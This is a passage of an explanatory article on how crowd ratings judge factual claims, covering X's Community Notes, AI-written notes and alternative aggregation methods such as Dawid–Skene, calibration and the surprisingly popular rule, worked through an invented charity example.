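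In a test on the live site, people who could see the notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the tweets than people who couldn't. This is good evidence that notes change behaviour, but not evidence for bridging in particular, because the comparison was with no notes.

We also can't use the surveys to tell the second note in the example from the third. They measured whether people stopped agreeing with the tweet, and a fluent but mistaken note could have that effect too. Surprisingly, the notes had no clear effect on whether people called the tweet "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accept a correction but feel that the tweet still expresses some larger truth.

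### Partisan raters and the pressure to agree

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied partisanship in the Community Notes pilot in 2022. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues summarise that study as finding that users are motivated to correct people they disagree with. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), contributors tended to write notes on political opponents' posts and were more likely to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

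The equation corrects fairly well for bias in the ratings. If someone marks down everything from the other side, the algorithm assigns them a viewpoint far from zero. It then predicts their low ratings of those notes, so the ratings have little effect on the notes' scores. The algorithm can't correct for bias in which posts get notes, because it only scores notes that somebody has written. If one party has more active contributors, the other party's false posts will attract more notes.

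It is also hard to say how much of this is bias, because opponents' notes might really be worse, at least on the subjects where the parties clash. Showing raters the same note under different authors' names would help to answer this question.

Contributors also have a reason to agree with the majority. In September 2022, the site began scoring them on how often their ratings matched the final result, and using the score to decide who could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after October of that year. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

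Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters had started to guess what the majority would say. If so, the change produces correlated errors, much as visible votes do on other sites, and weakens the disagreement that bridging relies on. But that correlation would also fall if raters had become less partisan and paid more attention to the notes themselves. The programme was also changing in other ways, as X began displaying notes beneath posts on the main site in November 2022. Raters who had joined before the change moved further than newcomers did, which supports the guessing explanation.

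One paper proposes giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint and leniency. A rater who consistently dissents would then keep some influence, and in the paper's tests the method predicted new ratings better. But predictable ratings aren't necessarily right. A rater who always falls for elegant prose is more predictable than one who occasionally opens a link and finds a mistake.

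### Why too few ratings hide good notes

In a simulation, unlike in real data, the true helpfulness of every note is known. Truong and colleagues first had 2,000 simulated raters each score the same 2,000 notes. The algorithm failed to display only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. The reported error rates imply that about 530 notes were helpful, and that the algorithm missed seven of them and displayed about 40 notes that were not helpful.

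Real contributors rate only a tiny fraction of the notes. To imitate this, Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X. On average, each note was rated by 92 people, fewer than 1 per cent of the raters. With ratings this sparse, the algorithm failed to display over 40 per cent of helpful notes, though elsewhere in the paper the figure is 30 to 40 per cent for the simplest case, with no polarisation. When raters differed widely in leniency, the algorithm failed to display more than 80 per cent of helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it displayed were unhelpful.

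The two sets of simulations differed in the number of ratings, and notes in the larger set also varied twice as much in helpfulness. The extra variation should have made the task easier, because fewer notes were close to the threshold, so the missing ratings are still the most likely cause.

The equation shows one way this happens. Suppose that only the mayor's supporters come across the sound note, and 18 of 20 rate it helpful. Subtracting μ leaves an average of 0.73, which could mean that the note is helpful or that it suits supporters. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, so the result depends on the penalties. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times as high as the one on viewpoint, the algorithm attributes five times as much of the average to viewpoint. The note ends up with a viewpoint of 0.59 and a helpfulness of 0.12, and X doesn't display it. Many opponents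 might have rated the note helpful if they had seen it, so its low score doesn't mean that it is bad.

In the simulations, there were fewer errors when raters chose notes with the opposite slant to their own, and more when they chose notes that shared their slant. The tendency to check opponents, which Allen, Martel and Rand found, may therefore do some good if people rate the notes honestly. Truong and colleagues also found that a small minority of raters can keep many good notes from appearing by deliberately marking them down.

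The simulated raters follow the same equation that the algorithm uses to score them. Their viewpoints differ along a single line, while real people also differ in other ways, such as age, religion and nationality. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes the simulation an easy test for the algorithm. They adjusted the simulation to match the real proportions of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings, but several combinations of settings would have matched equally well, so the 40 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for X. The simulation also can't show what happens to the polished but wrong note, because it defines a note's "true helpfulness" as the part of its appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint. A halo that everyone shares would therefore count as true helpfulness.

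### What happens after a note appears

X displayed 43,782 of the 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024 that Chuai and colleagues examined. Of those displayed, 13,202, or 30.2 per cent, later disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear than others, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors and by people with many followers.

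To find out why, the researchers compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after. They divided raters according to how similar their ratings were to those of the note's author. The number of ratings jumped by 39 per cent as soon as a note appeared, and helpful ratings increased more than unhelpful ones. But like-minded and opposed raters moved in different directions. The table gives the change in helpful minus unhelpful ratings per note in each quarter of an hour:

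| | All displayed notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded raters | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Opposed raters | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Opposed raters gave only 7.9 per cent of the ratings in those eight hours, but their ratings matter because bridging gives little credit for more praise from like-minded raters. When Chuai and colleagues removed the opposed raters' ratings and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances more than the notes' quality does.

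That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Leaving out a note's harshest critics will usually raise its score, whether or not they were right. The researchers also seem to have measured similarity using ratings from the whole period, including some of the ratings they wanted to explain. If so, disliking a note would make a rater slightly more likely to be classed as opposed to its author.

Some notes would disappear even if nobody behaved badly. In the worked example, a note needs 63 per cent approval from a balanced crowd to score 0.40 (0.40 × 1.15 + 0.17 = 0.63). A note that 60 per cent of contributors would approve of shouldn't appear, but it has a 42 per cent chance of passing after 20 ratings and a 21 per cent chance after 200. Many such notes would appear early by luck and disappear later. X delays notes by 30 minutes or more to reduce this problem, but it introduced the current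 form of this delay after the period that Chuai and colleagues studied.

Even the real part of the split has several possible causes. Suppose ten opponents of the mayor rate a note Not Helpful within an hour after it appears. They may dislike anything that defends the mayor, which would be bias. They may know something about the contract that earlier raters didn't, which would be honest disagreement. Or they may have arranged it among themselves, which would be coordination. The data would contain the same ten ratings in each case. Displaying a note also brings in new raters, so a change in its average rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Chuai and colleagues accept that their data can't separate bias, disagreement and coordination, and suggest adding surveys or experiments. X could estimate how display affects ratings by randomly delaying some notes that had passed and comparing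 their ratings with those of notes already on display.

### Missing notes in the 2026 midterms

Most criticism of Community Notes in 2026 has been about false posts that have no note. Shortly before the American midterm elections in November, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked at posts on X that made false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1 per cent of them had no note and 13 had one, which implies a sample of nearly 190 posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, made at least four of the false claims.

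The NewsGuard figure measures coverage, or how often a note appears where one is needed. It doesn't measure how well the crowd judged the notes. A post may lack a note because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated it, because only one side liked it, or because raters wrongly rejected it. Only the last is clearly a failure of judgement. Low coverage is also partly deliberate on a site that sets a high bar for display. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes to avoid displaying bad ones.

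DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press and the state's governor disputed it, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none got through the rating process because raters from opposing camps did not agree on them. DiResta, a researcher who has supported Community Notes since 2022, still sees value in requiring agreement, because a correction from a mixed crowd may convince people who distrust professional fact-checkers.

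Some posts without a note don't need one. On Election Day in 2024, Poynter (2024) examined 166 popular posts about the election, with 849 proposed notes. Only 24 of the notes were rated helpful, but just 55 of the posts made claims that anyone could check, and the rest were opinions or predictions.

Notes can also come too late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10 per cent of the popular false claims in its sample received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which posts got about 50 per cent fewer reposts if the note came within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer if it came after about 48. More recently, R Street found a median of about six hours, but it measured from the writing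 of the note to the first verdict and excluded notes that never got one, so the lower figure doesn't show that the system has become faster.

Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with its own Community Notes. As on X, people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful (Meta, *Community Notes*). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that, among posts the news agency AFP had debunked, 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5 per cent of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sides can be right, because the crowd may write many notes about other things. The comparison shows that the crowd rarely covers what professionals choose to check, but it doesn't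 measure how many false posts the crowd misses overall.

In a second analysis, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared in the month before the midterms. About a quarter (1,669) were about American politics, and some corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. This problem of judgement fits the equation, because raters who usually disagree can easily agree that a note is helpful without asking whether it corrects anything.

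Outsiders can't yet examine Meta's raters as closely as X's. X publishes its code and data, which let Chuai and colleagues study what happened after notes appeared. As of November 2026, Meta published only successful notes, so nobody else could calculate how many good notes it had rejected or whether its raters split along party lines. In September, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, although its Oversight Board had said that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

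### Notes written by AI

Since late 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, which people then rate. R Street, an American think tank that opposes government regulation of moderation, studied the first seven months, up to March 2026:

| Result | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needs More Ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |

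R Street argues that the low display rate is a poor measure of the notes' quality, because most notes never receive a verdict. Among notes that did, 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human notes succeeded. R Street identified 7,040 AI notes that lacked enough ratings, and estimates that about 6,200 of them would be displayed if people rated them. The estimate assumes that notes few people have looked at are as good as notes that many people have looked at.

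Extra raters would solve only part of the problem. R Street divides the roughly 22,500 AI notes waiting for more ratings into those that were short of ratings and those that X's algorithm had blocked because their support came mostly from one side. The second group must contain about 15,500 notes, more than two thirds of the total. R Street's report says that these corrections, on wars and political disputes, may be the most valuable.

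The AI writers' success is not a pure measure of quality either. They can submit notes only on posts they consider misleading, whereas 18 per cent of human notes say that a post is not misleading, so the two groups were writing about different things. The AI notes were also longer and had more links, and raters complained less often that they were biased or speculative. R Street suggests that the AI writers are well suited to the qualities that bridging rewards, but those qualities may not always come with accuracy. If raters also give credit for polish itself, AI can use it to make a mistaken note more persuasive.

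Eight AI accounts now write half of the notes on X, according to a report listed in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, and DiResta found that X itself runs the six that dominate. Different people make different mistakes, but if these accounts use similar systems, the same mistake about a source could appear in hundreds of notes, and raters from both parties might miss it for the same reason.

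AI writers would also make the missing experiment easy to run. X could ask one to write the same correction in plain and in polished prose, with the same link, and show each version to a random half of the raters. If the polished version scored higher, the difference would measure how much the polish added to the note's "helpfulness" rating.

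## Can a way of combining answers correct a mistake that most people share?

Bridging cancels a bias that divides raters into two opposing camps, and the halo impression model corrects for differences between raters' impressions of the same text. Neither removes a shared bias, which is b in the error formula. Other methods might reduce it, but most need information beyond the ratings.

An invented example shows how they differ. The popular founder of a children's charity says in an interview that 90 per cent of donations go straight to projects. The charity's accounts put the figure at 55 per cent, so the claim deserves about 20 on a truthfulness scale from 0 to 100. Ten people rate it:

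| Raters | Scores |
|---|---|
| Three who read the accounts | 15, 20, 25 |
| Seven who relied on the interview | 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75, 95 |

The mean is 56, which is 36 points too high. If scores above 50 count as votes for "true", the vote is seven to three in favour. Adding a thousand raters with the same habits would barely change either result.

### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest alternatives to the mean use only the ratings. A median is the middle score, and a trimmed mean is the average after dropping the highest and lowest scores. Both limit the influence of extreme raters. Galton preferred the median for this reason, complaining that the mean gives cranks a vote "in proportion to their crankiness".

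The median score for the founder's claim is 65, which is worse than the mean. Dropping the top and bottom scores gives a mean of 56.25, and dropping three from each end gives 65 again. The three accurate raters gave the lowest scores, and the median doesn't depend on how low those scores are. It would still be 65 if all three had given the claim 0.

A median works well when the biased raters are a minority. If seven people who had read the accounts gave 20 and three fans gave 70, the median would be 20 and the mean 35. A platform worried about small groups of fans voting together therefore has a good reason to use the median. But if every rater is too generous by the same amount, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all rise by that amount. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*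 that such measures may help in some cases but tend not to address the underlying bias.

*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) compared some of these rules on social claims. Ten crowd workers rated each of 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, and the researchers repeated this with three rating scales. The mean agreed with expert verdicts better than the median did. The most common answer tended to overrate false statements more than the mean did.

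Roitero and colleagues based this comparison on charts rather than a formal test, but the result has a plausible explanation. Suppose six workers call a statement "false" and the other four call it a lie. If those four had called it "true" instead, only the mean would change, because the most common answer and the median would both still be "false". In the same way, three low scores pull the mean down by a few points on the founder's claim, though not nearly far enough to correct the mistake.

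### Giving reliable raters more weight

A platform could give more weight to the three people who read the accounts, if it knew who they were. It could look for reliable raters by checking how they do on other claims, but it usually doesn't know the right answers to those either.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, tackled this problem for medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the patient's "true" response. Their method estimates the answers and the raters' error rates together. Applied to claims that are either true or false, it works like this:

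1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and record how often the rater calls a true claim true and a false claim false.
3. Use these rates to work out the probability that each claim is true, given everyone's labels.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities as the provisional answers, and stop when they no longer change.

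Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a guide to one software version, calls step 3 the E-step and step 2 the M-step. In step 3, the odds that a claim is true start at the overall ratio of true to false claims. Each rater's label then multiplies the odds by

P(this label if the claim is true) / P(this label if the claim is false)

Suppose our ten raters have also labelled nine other claims. Three are earlier claims by the founder, all false, and the raters split on them as before. The other six are ordinary claims, three true and three false, and everyone labelled them correctly. The majority is therefore wrong about all four of the founder's claims and right about the rest, which gives seven provisional answers of "true" and three of "false".

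The seven interview raters match every provisional answer. The three who read the accounts match only six out of ten, because they called the founder's four claims false. To avoid treating anyone as infallible, we can add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each count:

| | Chance of calling a "true" claim true | Chance of calling a "false" claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Seven interview raters | 8/9 | 4/5 |
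| Three who read the accounts | 4/9 | 4/5 |

Each "true" from an interview rater now multiplies the odds that the founder's claim is true by (8/9)/(1/5), or 4.4. Each "false" from someone who read the accounts multiplies them by (5/9)/(4/5), or 0.69, which lowers them only slightly. Starting from odds of 7 to 3, the algorithm reaches about 27,000 to 1. A majority vote would also have wrongly judged the claim true, but without the near certainty.

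The labels could also be explained if the founder's four claims were all false and the seven interview raters called false claims true more than half the time. But this explanation requires seven unreliable raters instead of three, and its likelihood, the method's measure of fit, is about 200 million times lower. The algorithm assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it counts the answers of seven people fooled by one interview as seven separate pieces of evidence.

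*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic limitation of some related models. If we reverse every answer and swap which raters count as good and bad, the model fits the labels equally well. The researchers mitigate this by starting from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that most people are usually right.

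Item response models, which are related, also allow some claims to be harder than others. In the simplest version, a rater with ability a judges a claim of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(d−a)). A rater with an ability of 1 is right 73 per cent of the time on a claim of difficulty 0, but only 27 per cent of the time on one of difficulty 2. The model can therefore describe a claim that fools most people. But if seven raters call a claim true and three call it false, the claim could be fairly easy and true or hard and false, and telling which requires the same raters' results on other claims.

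That can work if the careful raters are noticeably more accurate on other claims. Suppose that, over hundreds of ordinary claims, the interview raters are right 60 per cent of the time and the people who read the accounts are right 95 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds that the claim is true, each "true" vote multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "false" vote divides them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The seven "true" votes multiply the odds by 17 and the three "false" votes divide them by 6,859, so the odds are about 400 to 1 that the claim is false. The method fails when people who judge most claims well are still misled by this particular founder.

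Wullschleger and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene method, item response models and several other methods on six collections of labelled items with known answers. Item response models did best on four of the six, by small margins. On most of the collections, these models also estimated raters' abilities almost as well as they would have if given the right answers. But the majority vote was right on 70 to 99 per cent of the items in each collection, so the study mostly tested the methods on items where the crowd didn't share a mistake.

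The collections covered pictures, music, film reviews and whether one sentence follows from another, but none contained news or political claims. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates could be biased against people with "valid, but non-majority views". X's filter on Community Notes raters carries the same risk.

### Subtracting a bias measured on known answers

If a platform has some claims with known answers, it can use calibration instead of relying on the majority. It measures how far the crowd's average is from the truth on those claims, then subtracts the difference from new scores.

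Suppose fact-checkers have settled the nine other claims. The ten raters' scores were on average 8 points too high for ordinary claims and 34 points too high for the founder's. The platform could use either figure, or the average of the two. The table shows what happens to the founder's new claim and to a new ordinary claim with the usual bias of 8 points:

| Amount subtracted | Founder's claim (should be 20) | Ordinary claim (should be 50) |
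|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 58 |
| 8, from ordinary claims | 48 | 50 |
| 34, from the founder's earlier claims | 22 | 24 |
| 21, from both | 35 | 37 |

Calibration nearly solves the problem when the platform uses the founder's own record. The figure from ordinary claims helps much less, and the combined figure moves the ordinary claim's score from 8 points too high to 13 points too low. A correction makes a score more accurate only if it moves the score in the right direction and is less than twice the actual bias.

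Suppose the bias has an average of B across claims and a standard deviation of s, and the platform estimates B from m claims with known answers. If the crowd is large enough for individual errors to vanish, the expected squared error is B² + s² without a correction and s² + s²/m with one. The correction helps when B² is greater than s²/m. If B is 10 points and s is 20, it helps when there are more than four known claims. But even a hundred known claims would only reduce the expected squared error from 500 to 404, because most of the error arises because the bias varies between claims.

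In the study by Draws and colleagues, for instance, subtracting the average overestimate from every score would cut the error for statements from Australia's Labor party by almost two thirds. But it would triple the error for the Liberal party, whose statements would then be rated a quarter of a level too low.

Calibrating separately for each party or speaker would help, but it requires enough settled claims from each of them, and a likeable new speaker has none. The bias can also change when a speaker loses popularity. It may even depend on whether the claim is true, because scores can't go above the top of the scale. If the founder's next claim is true and deserves 90, the raters can't score it 34 points too high. If they give it 95, subtracting 34 would lower the score to 61, much further from 90 than the uncorrected score.

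Kao and colleagues showed that a correction can work when the bias follows a regular pattern. They asked 812 people to estimate how many objects were in a jar, using five jars that held between 54 and 27,852 objects. Most people guessed too low when the number was large, while a few guessed far too high. The median was too low for four of the five jars, and the mean was too high for four.

The bias changed steadily with the number of objects. If J is the true number, the researchers found that the average logarithm of the guesses was about 0.87 ln J + 0.68. For a jar of 659 objects, this implies a median guess of about 559, which is 15 per cent too low. For the largest jar it implies a median 48 per cent too low, so no fixed correction would suit both. Kao and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards:

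corrected median = exp[(ln(median) − 0.68)/0.87]

The corrected median changes a median guess of 559 to 659. Two other new measures are a corrected mean and one that finds the number most likely to have produced the whole set of guesses. In simulations, these three beat each of five standard measures, including the ordinary median and a trimmed mean, 58 to 78 per cent of the time.

The simulated guesses came from the same formulas as the corrections, which gave the new measures an advantage. With guesses drawn from the real data, the results were weaker, and the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard measures. Kao and colleagues needed about 200 real guesses with known answers before all their measures outperformed the standard ones.

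Copying can also make a correction based on independent guesses less accurate. When Kao and colleagues simulated people adjusting their guesses towards each other's, the measure that had been best for independent guesses became much less accurate, while the corrected mean stayed accurate. A voting site would therefore need to calibrate its correction on votes cast under its normal conditions, or choose one that stays accurate when people copy each other.

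How people misjudge the number of objects in a jar depends largely on the true number, whereas the bias in judging a social claim, such as whether a founder is honest, may depend on the speaker, the wording and the week's news. The closest evidence on social claims comes from computer models that learn to predict experts' verdicts from crowd ratings. Soprano and colleagues report that models can do this for politicians' statements, using the crowd ratings they collected. In Godel's study of news articles, the best models of this kind agreed with fact-checkers more often than the crowd's most common answer did. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from removing a shared bias.

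### The answer that is more popular than people expect

If nobody has settled any earlier claims, the platform can still ask raters both for their own answer and for the share of other people they think will give each answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed this method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. It selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

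Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this also expect most people to get it wrong.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people (95 per cent) would say it is. In the actual world, two thirds do. Everyone knows these percentages but not which world they are in, and common knowledge about the city puts the odds that it is the capital at 7 to 5.

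Each person also has some private evidence, which decides their vote. For someone who votes yes, this evidence multiplies the odds that Philadelphia is the capital by (20/21)/(2/3), raising them from 7:5 to 2:1. This person is therefore two thirds sure that Philadelphia is the capital, in which case 95 per cent would say yes, and one third sure that it isn't, in which case 67 per cent would. They predict that (2/3 × 95) + (1/3 × 67), or 86 per cent, will say yes. Someone who votes no is five sixths sure that Philadelphia isn't the capital and predicts that 71 per cent will say yes.

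Prelec and colleagues also give numbers for Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
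| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for Philadelphia and Columbia, but the correct answers are opposite, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. Comparing the votes with people's predictions of how others would vote distinguishes the two cities, because "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia.

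The rule works in this model because an answer gets a larger share of the vote in the world where it is correct than in the world where it is wrong. People don't know which world they are in, so they predict a share between the two. The correct answer therefore gets a larger share than predicted, even if most people reject it.

This proof makes demanding assumptions. Raters must reason correctly about probabilities, know how people would vote in either world, and have independent private evidence, and the crowd must be very large. Prelec and colleagues show that some departures from these assumptions are harmless. For example, if people find the predictions too difficult and just say 50 per cent, the result moves towards an ordinary majority vote.

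### Who knows that the majority is wrong?

Seven of the ten raters called the founder's claim true. Suppose these seven predict that 75 per cent of people will call it true, and the three who read the accounts predict 80 per cent because they know that few people check. The average prediction is 76.5 per cent. Only 70 per cent said "true", so "false" is surprisingly popular, and the method corrects the mistake by choosing it.

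If the three people who read the accounts assume that others have read them too, they might predict that only 40 per cent will say "true". The average prediction is then 64.5 per cent and "true" wins. The method works only if the careful minority understand how strongly the founder's charm affects everyone else.

A mistaken minority may also expect to be outnumbered. Suppose the claim is true, and three conspiracy theorists call it false while predicting that 80 per cent of people will believe it. The numbers are the same as when the three had read the accounts, so the method picks "false" again. In the model, people in the minority have good evidence that others lack, but people who think they have seen through a cover-up can give the same answers without it. This problem seems more likely with political claims than with state capitals.

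Prelec and colleagues warn about manipulation on controversial topics. If one of the founder's seven supporters predicts that nobody will say "true", the average prediction falls from 76.5 to 69 per cent and "true" wins. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the original rule as one for people who don't answer strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and honest answers, which would be easier to use with paid workers than with volunteers.

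### Tests on trivia, art, sport and elections

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting, or about 79 errors for every 100 made by majority voting.

The improvement was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. The questions about capitals suited the method because each paired a state with its largest city, which is often a tempting wrong answer. In the general knowledge test, most people predicted that the votes would split fairly evenly, so their predictions gave the method little useful information. That test was also the only one with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that many fact-checking studies use to recruit raters.

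The art test is the most relevant to a shared bias. People tend to assume that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, sensibly, since most are. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10 per cent chance. The surprisingly popular rule in effect called a work expensive when about a quarter of the professionals did. The rule might also help if raters overrate political claims because they assume that most published statements are true, though Prelec and colleagues didn't test this.

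Later tests have been less encouraging. Michael Lee and colleagues used the rule to predict American football games in 2017 and first reported 174 correct predictions out of 256. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi) reports that fixing a coding error lowered the count to 170, slightly worse than taking the most common prediction.

The rule can overturn a correct majority, as it did for one of their games. Participants expected 20 per cent of people to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22 per cent did. The rule therefore selected the Browns, but the Steelers won. With 50 raters, a share of 22 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. A platform could require a larger gap before overruling the majority.

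Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies. They also used knowledge tests to identify experts in the first two, while the basketball group consisted largely of fans who knew the game well. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
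|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Football, tested experts | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| 2018 US elections, everyone | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| 2018 US elections, self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| 2018 US elections, tested experts | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Basketball | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

The method did best among people with proven knowledge, but even among the tested election experts it beat majority voting by only three and a half races out of 110 (counting ties as half). People who merely described themselves as experts did worse with it than without it, so a platform couldn't just invite confident raters.

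These studies may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Prelec and colleagues simulated 30 people answering 50 questions and found a statistically significant advantage only 40 per cent of the time, even when the model's assumptions held. Forecasts may also be a poor test, because nobody knows the result of a future game, whereas some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. A published claim about a charity's accounts is more like the question about the capital, because a careful minority can look up the answer.

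Election forecasts are the closest of these tests to public affairs, but forecasters predict who will win, not whether a politician's statement is true. *SP-Rank* (2026) notes that earlier tests relied on simulations or small groups, and provides a larger dataset of people's rankings and their predictions of others' rankings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority voting at combining answers from language models, and proposes an inverted version. Neither paper establishes whether the rule helps people judge news. A fact-checking study could test this by also asking raters what share of others will call the claim true.

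### When everyone has seen the same interview

Palley and Soll developed a similar method for numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Each rater gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. Their technique, pivoting, uses the two answers to separate what everybody knows from what each person knows privately.

Suppose each rater puts a weight of w on their private evidence and 1 − w on a shared source, such as the founder's interview. The shared source suggests a score of S, while the private evidence averages out at the correct score, θ. The mean score of a large crowd is then

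M = (1 − w)S + wθ

To predict the others' scores, each rater has to guess what private evidence they have. A rater's best guess is their own score, which is M on average. The average prediction is therefore

G = (1 − w)S + wM

Subtracting gives M − G = w(θ − M), which rearranges to

θ = M + (M − G)/w

The platform has M and G but usually not w. The "minimal pivot" sets w to 1, so the corrected score is 2M − G. In this model, this correction always moves the average towards the truth and never past it.

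The ten raters gave the founder's claim an average of 56. Suppose the three who read the accounts predict that others will average 61, and the seven interview raters predict 71. The average prediction is then 68, so the minimal pivot gives 2 × 56 − 68, or 44. That is still 24 points too high, but the simple average was 36 points too high. If the platform somehow knew that w was one third, the full formula would give the correct score of 20.

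The correction depends on raters realising how far their evidence overlaps. If each rater expects others to give the same score they did, G equals M and the score stays at 56. If raters overestimate how sceptical others are, and predict an average of 50, the correction raises the score to 62. A halo could easily cause this overestimate because raters, like Nisbett and Wilson's students, may not notice their own halo and so may not expect others to have one.

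Palley's dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, reports that the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the average in three experiments, two of them with real-world forecasts. In a task about the bias of a coin, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true answer was near the middle of the scale and less when it was near either end. That would be a drawback for fact-checking, because plainly false claims belong near one end.

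*Neutral Pivoting* builds on the minimal pivot but moves the average further. This should help when the gap between scores and predictions comes from shared information, but it would do more harm than the minimal pivot when the predictions are misleading. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) instead use people's predictions of others' forecasts to decide how to combine the forecasts. A version of their method beat all the alternatives they tried on 500 yes-or-no problems. This suggests that predictions about other people can be useful, but the problems did not test whether a likeable speaker biases a crowd.

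### The ten ratings compared

The table gives each method's result for the founder's claim, which should score 20 or come out as "false":

| Method | Extra information needed | Result | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 56 | News and politicians' statements |
| Median | None | 65 | Politicians' statements, jars |
| Trimmed mean | None | 56 | Jars |
| Dawid–Skene | Labels on other claims | "True" | Pictures, music, short texts |
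| Calibration on ordinary claims | Known answers | 48 | Jars, with related methods on news and politics |
| Calibration on the founder's claims | Known answers for this speaker | 22 | As above |
| Surprisingly popular | Predicted votes | "False" if the minority expects to be outnumbered | Trivia, skin lesions, art, sport, elections |
| Minimal pivot | Predicted average | 44 if raters recognise what they share | Coins and forecasts |

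None of these tests varied a speaker's likeability or the order of the evidence, so any benefit against halo or primacy effects is an inference. The methods that use predictions are probably more likely to correct a halo effect than a primacy effect, because raters may well know that a founder is popular and expect others to be generous. They are less likely to know that everyone else read the accusation before the rebuttal, or to guess how much that mattered.
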